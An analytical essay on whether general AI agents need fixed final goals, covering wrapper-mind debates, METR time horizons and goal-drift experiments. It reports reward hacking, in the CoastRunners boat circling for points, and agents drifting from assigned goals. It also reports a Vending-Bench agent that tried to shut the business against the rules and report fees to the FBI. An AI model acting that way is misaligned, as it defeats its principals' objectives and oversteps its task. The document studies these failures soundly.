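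Jiang and colleagues' experiments show the effect with much less data. They generated 1,000 random worlds of this size and gave agents 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random moves to learn from. In a typical world, the loss first fell and then rose as the agent planned further ahead. The best discount factor increased with more data, but even with 50 runs it averaged well below the true value of 0.99. An agent that chose its horizon by testing different ones on held-back data had a loss close to that of the best fixed horizon for each amount of data.

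They found the same pattern when computing power was limited instead of data. In a game called RockSample, a program knew the rules exactly but could simulate only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs. Although a game usually lasted hundreds of steps, the program always scored best at an intermediate search depth, which increased with the number of simulations. Searching too deep spread the simulations over too many possible futures.

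How much an agent loses by planning less far ahead depends on its environment. Jiang, Singh and Tewari study this in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, for agents with accurate models, which gain only reduced computation from a short horizon. One of their measures is how much the agent's actions affect the next state. If they have no effect, the agent can plan just one step ahead without losing anything. The thousand-request assistant is in this position, because its answer to one user doesn't change what the next user asks.

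Lefebvre and Durand also use the fact that any finite environment has a discount factor above which planning further ahead makes no difference. On the storeroom floor, if we ignore the spinning wheels, this threshold is about 0.69, where the robot switches from the shelf to the oven. Their results support the idea that a shorter planning horizon may help, especially when an agent can see only part of its situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varies the horizon from state to state, so that the agent plans less far ahead where errors in its model accumulate faster.

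These results are about how far ahead an agent should calculate, which can differ from how long it should keep its goal. A manager can aim for a profitable year by making one four-week plan after another. She keeps the same goal throughout, although her plans don't reach the end of the year until December. But she may never choose an investment that takes six months to pay off, unless she also has a waypoint she can use to judge that it is worthwhile.

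### Whether a small enough program must have goals

Some writers think limited resources favour a more basic kind of steadiness, because an agent may not have enough memory to behave well without pursuing goals. This argument came up in the comments on Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which shows that any policy maximises some utility function. One commenter, who had co-written an earlier paper with a version of Shah's construction, agreed with his main point but thought physical limits rule out most policies. An arbitrary policy needs a table listing a response to every possible history. If an agent can receive any of ten observations at each step, the table has 10²⁰ entries for histories of 20 steps and 10⁸⁰ for histories of 80 steps, about as many as the atoms in the observable universe.

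Shah replied that one could still build a robot that twitches at random. This shows that a small program needn't have goals, but a twitching robot isn't good at anything. The commenter wanted to defend a narrower claim, that real general intelligence requires goal-directed behaviour given the physical limits of the world. On this view, a system can depart somewhat from goal-directedness, but doing so reduces its performance more as it becomes more intelligent. Shah agreed with the broader point to the extent that it matched his own argument from economic efficiency.

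*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* tries to explain why a general agent would need goals in order to save memory. An agent that has to play 1,000 games with different rules could store separate tricks for each game, plus a way of telling which game it is playing. But it would need less memory if it learned a single procedure that takes the rules of any game and searches for winning moves. That procedure might also play a 1,001st game without further training, which 1,000 sets of tricks probably couldn't.

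The essay supports this with a simple model from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Suppose training can supply a total effort of P, which it must divide among N kinds of task that have nothing in common. It can spend some of this effort, f(x), on teaching the agent to search for solutions itself, which helps by an amount x on every task. The remaining effort goes into separate habits, so the agent's ability at each task is:

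x + (P − f(x)) / N

For example, suppose a bakery school has 1,000 hours to train an apprentice. It can divide them all equally among the recipes, or it can spend 400 hours teaching her to work out any recipe from first principles, which helps as much as 30 hours of practice on each one, and divide the remaining 600. With 10 recipes, the first method gives her 100 hours of practice on each, and the second gives her the equivalent of 60 + 30 = 90. With 1,000 recipes, the first gives her one hour on each, and the second gives her the equivalent of 30.6. The second method is better when there are 14 or more recipes.

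The model assumes that practice at one recipe doesn't help with any other. If the 1,000 recipes instead fall into ten families, and practice at one helps equally with the rest of its family, the school is back in the first case, where practice is better. The number of tasks therefore matters less than how many kinds of task need separate practice.

The argument also supports less than the essay concludes, which is that any sufficiently powerful AI will be an optimiser and that such systems will end the world before safer tools can prevent it. The memory-saving program in the example takes the rules of a game as input and tries to win that game. Like a goal-complete AI, it can pursue a different goal each time. Saving memory gives an agent a reason to have general machinery for reaching goals, but not to use it for one goal throughout its existence.

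Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a similar change in software. A Kubernetes operator, a program that manages a group of servers, follows a fixed policy that a developer wrote to restore the servers to their intended state. An AI agent built on a large language model can take a goal in ordinary language and produce a course of action that nobody wrote in advance. Foster admits that the distinction isn't completely sharp, because the model is also a fixed function while it runs.

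### The case for habits

Resource limits can also favour habits over the pursuit of goals. Searching for the best action may save memory, but it takes time when the agent has to act. A baker who smells burning does better to open the oven at once than to compare all her options first. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a limited agent in an unpredictable environment should probably have a range of default responses, some quicker and cruder than others.

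*Contra Strong Coherence* argues more broadly against treating capable systems as maximisers. It describes a spectrum whose far end is an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected value under one simple utility function. It argues that sophisticated systems in biology and machine learning look more like collections of processes that were associated with past success. For example, a baker may knead well by repeating movements that have worked before, without comparing each push with the alternatives.

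*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* provides some evidence for this from a program trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids enemies and saws to reach a coin. The levels varied but always followed the same rules. Researchers found features in one layer of the program's network that picked out coins, enemies and saws, but they couldn't interpret the rest. The essay infers that the program had learned tricks specific to the game and had no general method for understanding what it saw. Because this inference relies on what the researchers failed to find, it is weak evidence about how the program chose its moves.

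Habits can also keep an agent on a long task. A bakery assistant might order flour whenever the bin is half empty, pay every bill on the day it arrives, and call the mechanic if the oven won't light. He could keep the shop open for years by following these rules, even if he never thinks about keeping it open. But if the flour arrives full of weevils, he will leave it in the bin and won't order more, because the bin isn't half empty.

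## One fixed final objective or many changing ones

The assistant who left the weevils in the bin needed something that could overrule his habits. If he had wanted the shop to stay open and had checked his rules against that aim, he would have thrown out the flour and ordered more. According to the strongest view about general agents, every sufficiently capable one ends up with a fixed final objective, which determines when it keeps, drops or rewrites all its other goals.

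People on both sides of the debate call such an agent a wrapper-mind, because a fixed objective wraps around its abilities. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) treats a wrapper-mind's goal and a human's values as different kinds of thing. In an earlier essay, nostalgebraist asked why anyone expects advanced AI to have a fixed goal at all.

The challenge starts from how people get things done. A bakery owner who needs a van can compare prices, read a contract and haggle. The next day she can use the same abilities to plan her sister's wedding. These abilities can serve almost any sub-goal. She needs a target each time she uses them, but they work just as well without a permanent final goal. She may want the van to win a hotel contract, and the contract for some further reason, but next year her chain of reasons may end somewhere else. If her abilities don't need a permanent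 goal, it is unclear why a more capable agent's would.

### Aiming the part that invents new rules

Ruthenis answers in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* by looking at how agents come to exist. Evolution and neural network training both make small corrections that each improve the agent slightly by some criterion, R. He later explained that R meant the natural goal behind the rewards, such as finding the cheese in a maze, and not the reward signal itself.

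Ruthenis accepts that habits are enough in a narrow setting, and that a calculator needs no goals. But if the training covers a huge variety of settings, any stand-in for R will fail to match it in at least one of them, just as long queues and high takings did not go together on the day of the bad pies. An agent that pursues R itself avoids this problem, so he expects the corrections to push towards such an agent. Some settings will also leave the agent barely enough resources to succeed. Using any of them for other goals will then make it fail, so training should remove those goals, the most distracting ones fastest.

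The argument from scarcity depends on how training is scored. Suppose a bakery puts an apprentice through 1,000 practice weeks, and she spends €20 a week on flowers for the counter. Ten of those weeks would make a profit of less than €20 without the flowers, so buying them causes a loss. If the bakery scores her only on whether each week makes a profit, the flowers lower her score in just those ten weeks, and she can avoid this by not buying them when money is tight. If it scores her on total profit, the flowers lower her score every week. Under the first kind of scoring, scarcity favours agents that set their other goals aside when resources are short, which is a much weaker conclusion than that it favours agents with no other goals.

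A critic in the discussion said the argument conflates how an agent organises its motives with what it is motivated towards. A wrapper-mind that wanted something other than R could work out what R was and pursue it for as long as training lasted, so it would receive the same corrections as one that wanted R. The critic also suspected that the argument was a tautology, because whenever training produced an agent that didn't pursue R, Ruthenis could reply that the settings hadn't been varied enough.

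Ruthenis then gave a more specific argument:

1. In a sufficiently varied world, an agent can't store a ready-made rule for every situation.
2. It therefore needs a generator that makes new rules as it goes along.
3. Training strengthens the generator when its rules serve R, and otherwise weakens it or aims it closer to R.
4. When an old rule stops serving R, the generator must be able to suppress or rewrite it, so the generator ranks above the rules.
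5. Whatever the generator aims at therefore directs the whole agent.

The weevil example shows why this is appealing. An assistant with a generator could make a new rule about infested flour and let it override the old one about half-empty bins. Ruthenis thinks this ability is almost what people mean by general intelligence. He is less definite about the generator's form, which might be a fixed wrapper, something that emerges from many competing drives, or something more convoluted than either.

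### Whether the generator has to be in charge

The critic agreed that a capable agent needs to make new rules, but not that the part that makes them must outrank everything else. For example, a baker may have a habit of stopping to think whenever she works in a strange kitchen. That habit triggers her rule-making, and she works out a rule for the oven, remembers it and goes back to work.

Another commenter asked what an agent gains by representing R, suggesting that it could instead adopt the goal of winning at Go in one setting and of imitating a certain kind of writer in another, and that this might use less memory. Ruthenis replied by asking what would choose these goals, and what it would choose in a setting unlike any in training. One possible answer is the rule "do what the person in front of you asks", which gives the agent a new target with every request.

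The critic also doubted that training would keep the generator aimed at R, because training can correct only what an agent actually does. In the video game CoastRunners, a boat that is supposed to win a race can score points by circling in a lagoon. The reward for each circle strengthens the habit, so the boat hardly ever reaches the finish. Ruthenis replied that he had in mind a better-designed reward that was actually for winning.

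That reply doesn't apply to the critic's chess example, in which a program that already plays well is rewarded only for marching its king unprotected towards the enemy pawns. The program has learned to avoid this, so it never collects the reward and doesn't change. Even if it would make such a march once in a million games, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 more training games will contain none.

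Ruthenis expects any training that leads to general intelligence to produce a curious agent, which would find more of these opportunities. He adds that such training has to identify and reward useful creativity, where "useful" must mean useful for R. On his view, the better a training process is at producing general ability, the more accurately it aims that ability at R. The critic answers that the agent can also recognise creativity as useful for its own purposes. For example, an apprentice baker who invents recipes to impress a friend becomes more inventive, which also raises her marks at bakery school.

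Human evolution is the main example for both. Our ancestors lived under natural selection for a very long time, yet people can plan for almost any purpose, not just leaving descendants. Ruthenis had allowed for this, since he claims only that training moves agents towards wrapper-minds and says the movement may stop halfway, as it did with humans. But if the clearest example of a general agent stopped halfway, then an agent can be general without becoming a wrapper-mind.

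His own description of people supports the same point. He says that people have the machinery to be wrapper-minds, and that they work like one each time they solve a problem. They can also choose to act like wrapper-minds for longer, for instance to earn a first million dollars, but most of them change targets all the time. Someone who keeps a target for as long as a problem lasts and then picks another is persisting at each task without having a fixed final objective.

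### Drives that depend on the situation

*Contra Strong Coherence* asks why evolution never produced an intelligent system that maximises one simple utility function, if that were the best design. People instead evolved to value food and company for their own sake, as in Soares's example. The paper argues that such values change over time and become active in particular situations. For example, a baker may be generous when a regular customer is short of change and ruthless when a supplier is late, without comparing the two on a single scale.

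The author adds that agents with changeable values wouldn't choose to become maximisers, and asked one opponent whether he or she would take a pill that turned people into maximisers. The author would refuse it. Refusing makes sense if the pill deletes most of what a person cares about. It is harder to see why anyone would refuse a pill that only prevented waste, such as Grace's example of paying $6 for a gym membership no better than the $5 one. A person could take the second pill and keep all her concerns, so wanting to stop wasting things doesn't lead to a single simple goal.

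One commenter objected that animals and people are poor evidence because they can't rewrite their own minds. An AI that could do so might see that its competing influences were disorganised and replace them with something like a utility function, to get more of what it wanted. The author replied that this assumed the conclusion. I think the objection weakens the argument from biology, but it doesn't establish that the AI would then keep the same objective permanently.

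Another objection was that agents with changeable values can build fixed-goal agents, even if they never become fixed-goal agents themselves. They can always put a mind inside a loop that scores its plans against a fixed goal and carries out the best one. The commenter admitted that this design was inefficient and rather odd, but thought determined people could improve it. The author answered that nobody knows how to design a highly capable system by hand, and that the processes that do produce such systems don't produce maximisers. The commenter is probably right that a fixed-goal agent is possible, which is a good reason to worry about someone building one, but this isn't evidence that general agents must have fixed goals.

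Vladimir Nesov, commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, objected that many people who expect wrapper-minds already think of human values as one extremely complicated goal, which we would discover if we thought about it for long enough. So a long list of human concerns is not evidence against their view.

How many concerns an agent has is separate from whether they are stable. A bakery owner who cares about profit, good bread and her friends has a fixed final objective if she trades them off in exactly the same way all her life. An owner who cares about one thing at a time, profit this year and fame the next, has no fixed final objective. To support the fixed-objective claim, a complicated permanent goal would have to predict when her concerns change, which would mean Nesov's opponents are wrong about cases like hers. Shah's recipe can always produce a utility function that fits the changes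 afterwards, but such a function doesn't predict anything.

### A firm that grows more capable and less well arranged

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "coherence". In the 2026 discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a commenter complained that people were confusing two notions, and in a longer comment elsewhere proposed separate names for them. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts are arranged compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to combine many things towards a task.

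Suppose a bakery with five staff makes 480 loaves a day, and could make 500 if it rearranged its shifts and shelves. Ten years later it has 300 staff and makes 30,000. Two of its depots send half-empty vans to the same street, and the buying office orders rye that there is no oven time to bake. If the bakery fixed problems like these, it could make 40,000 with the same staff and ovens.

If we measure relative coherence by the share of attainable output, it has fallen from 96% to 75%. But the firm can now supply every school in the city by seven in the morning, which the original five could never have done. Its half-empty vans do little to help a corner shop that has to compete with it. The commenter similarly thought that Google is less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable.

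The same can happen to one person. A student who learns theorems from a textbook without connecting them to anything else can solve more problems than before, but her knowledge is less integrated. A second commenter distinguished this from parts that work against each other, as when someone repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment. The student has missed a chance to connect the theorems to what she already knew, but they don't damage that knowledge.

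Repairing such faults takes effort that an agent could spend on its goals. If reorganising the bakery costs €120,000 and adds €10,000 a month to profits, it pays for itself after a year. An owner whose lease ends in six months should therefore not reorganise, while one who wants the highest total profit over 30 years should do it now. The second commenter made the general point that an agent with more open-ended goals has more reason to fix its faults early. The commenter also suggested, without claiming evidence, that a small gain in intelligence might often make up for a large loss of coherence.

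Neither notion involves a permanent objective. The commenter who proposed the names found it contrived to treat people as getting ever better at pursuing some grand project. A person can get better at each of her projects and then take up an unrelated one. The commenter was open to the idea that minds eventually converge on a single project, but had seen no good analysis supporting it.

### Whether one reward is enough

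In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton hypothesised that "reward is enough". On this view, an agent that learns to maximise one reward in a rich enough world will develop the abilities we associate with intelligence, because it needs them to get more reward. For example, a bakery manager who is paid only a share of the year's profit has a reason to learn accounting, negotiation and how to mend an oven.

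What an agent learns depends as much on the richness of its world as on its reward. A manager who earned the same share of profit by pressing one button all day would learn only to do that.

If the hypothesis is true, one objective is enough to produce general ability, but it doesn't follow that one objective is necessary. Another manager might have learned accounting to please her father, haggling because her friends had a market stall, and oven repair for fun. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that an agent adopts the objective that produced it. Natural selection is arguably the best evidence for the hypothesis, since a single criterion, leaving descendants, produced humans, who can do mathematics and run bakeries. But humans spend most of their time pursuing things other than leaving descendants, so this also counts against the claim that a general agent must have a fixed final objective.

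Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, dispute the sufficiency claim, although Precup co-wrote the original paper. They argue that reward maximisation is insufficient in worlds that lack the Markov property, where an agent's current observation doesn't include everything that affects what happens next.

In such a world an agent has to construct a better state to act from. Researchers usually have the agent learn a good internal summary of what it has seen. Harutyunyan and colleagues are more interested in agents that do this by rearranging their surroundings, which the cognitive scientist David Kirsh calls spatial action. Expert Tetris players, for instance, turn the falling pieces on the screen even when they could do it in their heads. A baker can set out her ingredients in the order she will add them, so that she doesn't have to remember what has gone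 into the bowl.

This preparation may well increase the agent's reward, and Harutyunyan and colleagues think it should, but they claim that the pursuit of reward doesn't explain it well. The baker gets no reward for lining up her ingredients, and the benefit comes later, mixed up with everything else that affects the cake. Suppose the habit raises her success rate from 80% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, she would need to bake about 900 cakes with the habit and 900 without it. Harutyunyan and colleagues say that standard learning methods treat the effects of a missing state as noise, so an agent may discover such habits eventually, but not reliably. They also note that developers routinely add training objectives that shape an agent's internal representations, which suggests that agents learn too slowly from reward alone.

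This is a good argument about learning but a weaker one about what an agent should maximise. A designer who judges the baker only by her cakes can still give her the habit of setting out ingredients, because the habit leads to better cakes. Harutyunyan and colleagues anticipate the reply that an agent might weigh the benefits and drawbacks of using its surroundings, but they object that this replaces one hard optimisation problem with another and risks an infinite regress. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality avoids the regress, since the best program for a machine can contain a useful habit without calculating how much it helps.

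### Coherence as alignment between agent and environment

Harutyunyan and colleagues propose a second principle, coherence, to work alongside reward maximisation. By coherence they mean a good coupling between an agent and its environment. An agent becomes more coherent as it moves from confusion to clarity, for example when it finishes organising its workspace or suddenly understands a problem.

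Harutyunyan and colleagues build their definition on a common way of estimating how good an action is. The agent describes its situation with a list of numbers called features, φ, and has a list of weights, w, for each action. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The researchers treat the features as the environment's side of the relationship, since they represent how the environment appears, and the weights as the agent's side, since they represent what the agent values.

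They then let both be complex numbers. One can picture a complex number as an arrow with a length, |w| or |φ|, and a direction, θ, called its phase. For a single feature and weight, the product is

w*φ = |w||φ| × [cos(θ_φ − θ_w) + i sin(θ_φ − θ_w)]

The asterisk means that the phase of w is negated before multiplying, so the result depends on the difference between the two phases. The cosine gives the real part, which the agent tries to increase. The sine gives the imaginary part, which the paper calls "epistemic torque" and interprets as confusion or tension. Coherence is phase alignment, when the two arrows point the same way. The table shows the result for a weight of length 2 and a feature of length 3.

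| Phase difference | Real part | Imaginary part |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 0 |
| 60° | 3 | 5.2 |
| 90° | 0 | 6 |
| 180° | −6 | 0 |

An agent that starts 60° out of alignment can double its real value, from 3 to 6, by turning either arrow, without receiving any reward from the environment. Harutyunyan and colleagues hope to solve the baker's problem this way, because setting out the ingredients would become valuable as soon as it brought her into alignment with her kitchen. Full alignment may be unrealistic with many features, so they suggest using a standard coefficient that runs from 0 for no coherence to 1 for perfect alignment.

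They distinguish seeking alignment from merely reducing the imaginary part. An agent could make the imaginary part zero by setting all its weights to zero, just as it could avoid surprises by sitting in a dark room, but with zero weights it would value nothing. A coherent agent is supposed to face confusion and turn it into real value.

The definition also covers tools. In a well-known philosophical example, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Harutyunyan and colleagues count Otto's notebook among the features and Inga's memory among the weights, and either can contribute to alignment. The slip of paper above the baker's flour bins would count too, just as her memory of the order would.

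The mathematics doesn't yet support all their claims. They suggest that coherence generalises the Markov property, and that an agent no longer needs the history when the imaginary part vanishes. But the imaginary part also vanishes at 180°, where the two arrows point in opposite directions. They also describe the closest possible match as w = φ*, where φ* is φ with its phase reversed, and say that the product then reduces to |w|². Their formula gives that result for w = φ, but generally not for w = φ*.

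A more basic gap is that the formula alone doesn't link an agent's phases to what it doesn't know. Harutyunyan and colleagues assert that in a world without the Markov property, no weights can align with raw observations, because observations are real numbers. But a positive real feature and a positive real weight both have a phase of zero, so under the formula they align perfectly however little the agent understands. Harutyunyan and colleagues offer a conceptual sketch without experiments and leave the algorithms to later work. Those algorithms will also need a new rule for choosing actions, because complex numbers have no order, so an agent can't simply pick the largest.

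Even if they fill these gaps, an agent could be coherent in this sense without a fixed final objective. The baker who sets out her ingredients fits her kitchen equally well whether today's order is for rye or wheat. Harutyunyan and colleagues compare the pursuit of coherence to an infinite game, in which the agent keeps resolving new tensions as long as they arise in its environment.

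## How long AI agents keep to an assigned objective

Few developers need an AI agent to keep one objective permanently, but many want one that can keep to an assigned objective for a day. The best-known measure of progress towards this is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures whether agents complete tasks, so it reflects persistence only indirectly.

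### How METR finds the midpoint

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

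Each agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that this is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

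METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are separate jobs, like the clerk's 100,000 letters. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. The baker with the warped trays had this kind of problem.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and gave a horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. It also estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR can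 estimate a horizon accurately only if the agent fails enough of the longer tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

In November 2026, METR published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the evaluations add much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

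The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new values mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

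### What the horizon leaves out

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a piece of code in one go. An agent may therefore finish a 12-hour task after pursuing its goal for only an hour or two.

Holding the goal is also easier in these tests than in many jobs. METR's tasks come with clear, self-contained instructions, which usually stay in the agent's view. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences from real work that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalise a single mistake. Lee adds that in a real workplace, the goal may change while people are working on it.

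A success shows that the agent had the necessary skills and kept going for long enough. It doesn't show that the agent wanted the result in Soares's sense, because nobody tested whether it would keep pursuing that result when it met other kinds of obstacles.

A failure is harder to interpret. An agent can fail a long task because it lacks a skill, loses track of the goal or adopts another goal, and METR's score would be the same in all three cases.

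Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the analysis to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends at very different levels. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its own researchers' tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Naam argues from such data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI's tasks are messier and its people only estimated how long they would take. But the gap is large enough that a 12-hour horizon shouldn't be taken to mean that agents can do 12 hours of ordinary work.

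### Compounding error and a constant rate of failure

If an agent takes each step correctly 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing a 20-step task is about 36%.

Small gains in reliability therefore make a large difference to long tasks. The chance of success drops to one half after about 14 steps with a 5% error rate per step, but after 69 steps with a 1% rate. An agent can also improve by noticing and repairing its mistakes, so that they no longer ruin the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

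In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a continuous version of this model. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. This constant hazard gives

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Under this formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks should complete a quarter of four-hour tasks. The formula also fixes the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (log(0.8)/log(0.5)), and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

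We can test this prediction on three models that METR measured with its original set of tasks. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum summary by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | 80% horizon METR estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

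The prediction is too high each time, and more than three times too high for Claude Opus 4.5. Success falls sooner than the model predicts on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. However, the 80% figures aren't independent measurements, because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve. If that curve is too flat, the horizons will be too far apart.

OpenAI's figures provide a rough second test with different tasks. The longer tasks take people about twice as long as the shorter ones, so with a constant hazard (the same risk of failure every hour), the October success rate on the longer tasks would be 0.46², or 21%. The estimate was 35%. For March, the prediction is 5% and the estimate was 13%. Again, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict.

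### Why the prediction fails

The simplest explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent does equal numbers of two kinds of job. Its chance of success halves for every 30 minutes of human work on one kind and for every 40 hours on the other, so the hazard is constant within each kind. Across both kinds, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at about 22 minutes and 50% of the time at about 140 minutes, close to the figures for GPT-5. A single constant hazard with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 45 minutes.

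METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. The agent made six attempts at each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all six attempts on only one task in 64. The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

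Alternatively, the hazard may fall during a task. An agent that has understood the problem and chosen a good approach may be less likely to fail in the fifth hour than in the first. Average success rates can't distinguish this from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because in both cases the attempts that survive the early stages do better later. Telling the two apart would require recording when each attempt went wrong and comparing attempts at the same task.

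Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 80% figures in the table are also less secure, because all three are between 20 and 30 minutes, where difficulty changes so little that a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way.

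If agents mostly failed by forgetting or dropping their goal at a steady rate, the results should look more like Ord's model. GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, which suggests that its failures often came from a missing skill. This is weak evidence, because some tasks may also lead an agent to lose its goal every time.

### Competing goals in a trading simulation

To study whether agents keep their goals, researchers have to give the agents a chance to drop them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues did this with four models from 2024 in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, published at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. Because the models are old, the results are now mainly of historical interest, but few other experiments separate the possible causes of drift so carefully.

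Each agent managed a share portfolio for an imaginary firm, and its instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Other goals required different purchases because more profitable shares had higher emissions, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was serving.

In one setting, the agents spent 30 simulated quarters receiving news and emails that favoured the other goal, such as investors' complaints about poor returns or a newspaper's praise for a more profitable competitor. None of the messages told the agent to change its goal. In another setting, the agent first had to make profits for between 2 and 64 quarters, as a step towards reducing emissions later. It was supposed to notice when the firm's assets reached a set value and then return to its original goal. A further setting combined the switch with the messages.

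Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run in which the agent had the same goal but no pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure would score 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. This comparison helps to separate drift from lack of skill, because an agent that chose shares badly in both runs would get a low score. After a switch of goals, they also scored drift through inaction, where the agent kept shares it should have sold.

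All four models drifted under pressure when the goal was stated in ordinary terms. Scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the alternative. Messages caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. Some agents may therefore have remembered the goal but given it less weight than something they had learned in training.

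Agents had much more trouble when their goals switched, even with the stronger instructions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-making. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs. But after 64 quarters, under pressure from messages, it failed to sell most of its high-emission shares, giving it an inaction score of 0.72. In general, agents were worse at undoing old investments than at making the right new ones.

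Arike and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Distance from the instructions.** They replaced the profit-making phase with a single repeated token, a short piece of text, to make a message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared.
- **A complicated portfolio.** They kept the shares but deleted the agent's history. Drift no longer increased with the length of the earlier phase.
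- **Copying earlier behaviour.** They replaced the agent's own past replies with meaningless strings. Agents drifted more as the number of these replies grew.
- **Poor reasoning about the goal.** They had GPT-4o mini continue from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than usual, and Claude drifted a little more.

They conclude that agents drift largely because they imitate their own history, but they call the evidence only suggestive, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. In the test with meaningless strings, the score also rises if an agent copies nonsense and fails to trade, which is a different fault from pursuing profit. But imitation would explain why the newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* often drifted after reading a weaker agent's record.

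### A vending machine run for months

Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business described earlier, puts less pressure on an agent to abandon its goal but gives it far more time to drift from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs, but Backlund and Petersson found that every model failed badly in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into long loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered.

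In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its deliveries had failed and decided to close the business, which the simulation doesn't allow. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. It had understood its original goal well enough, but the mistake led it to take up a different one.

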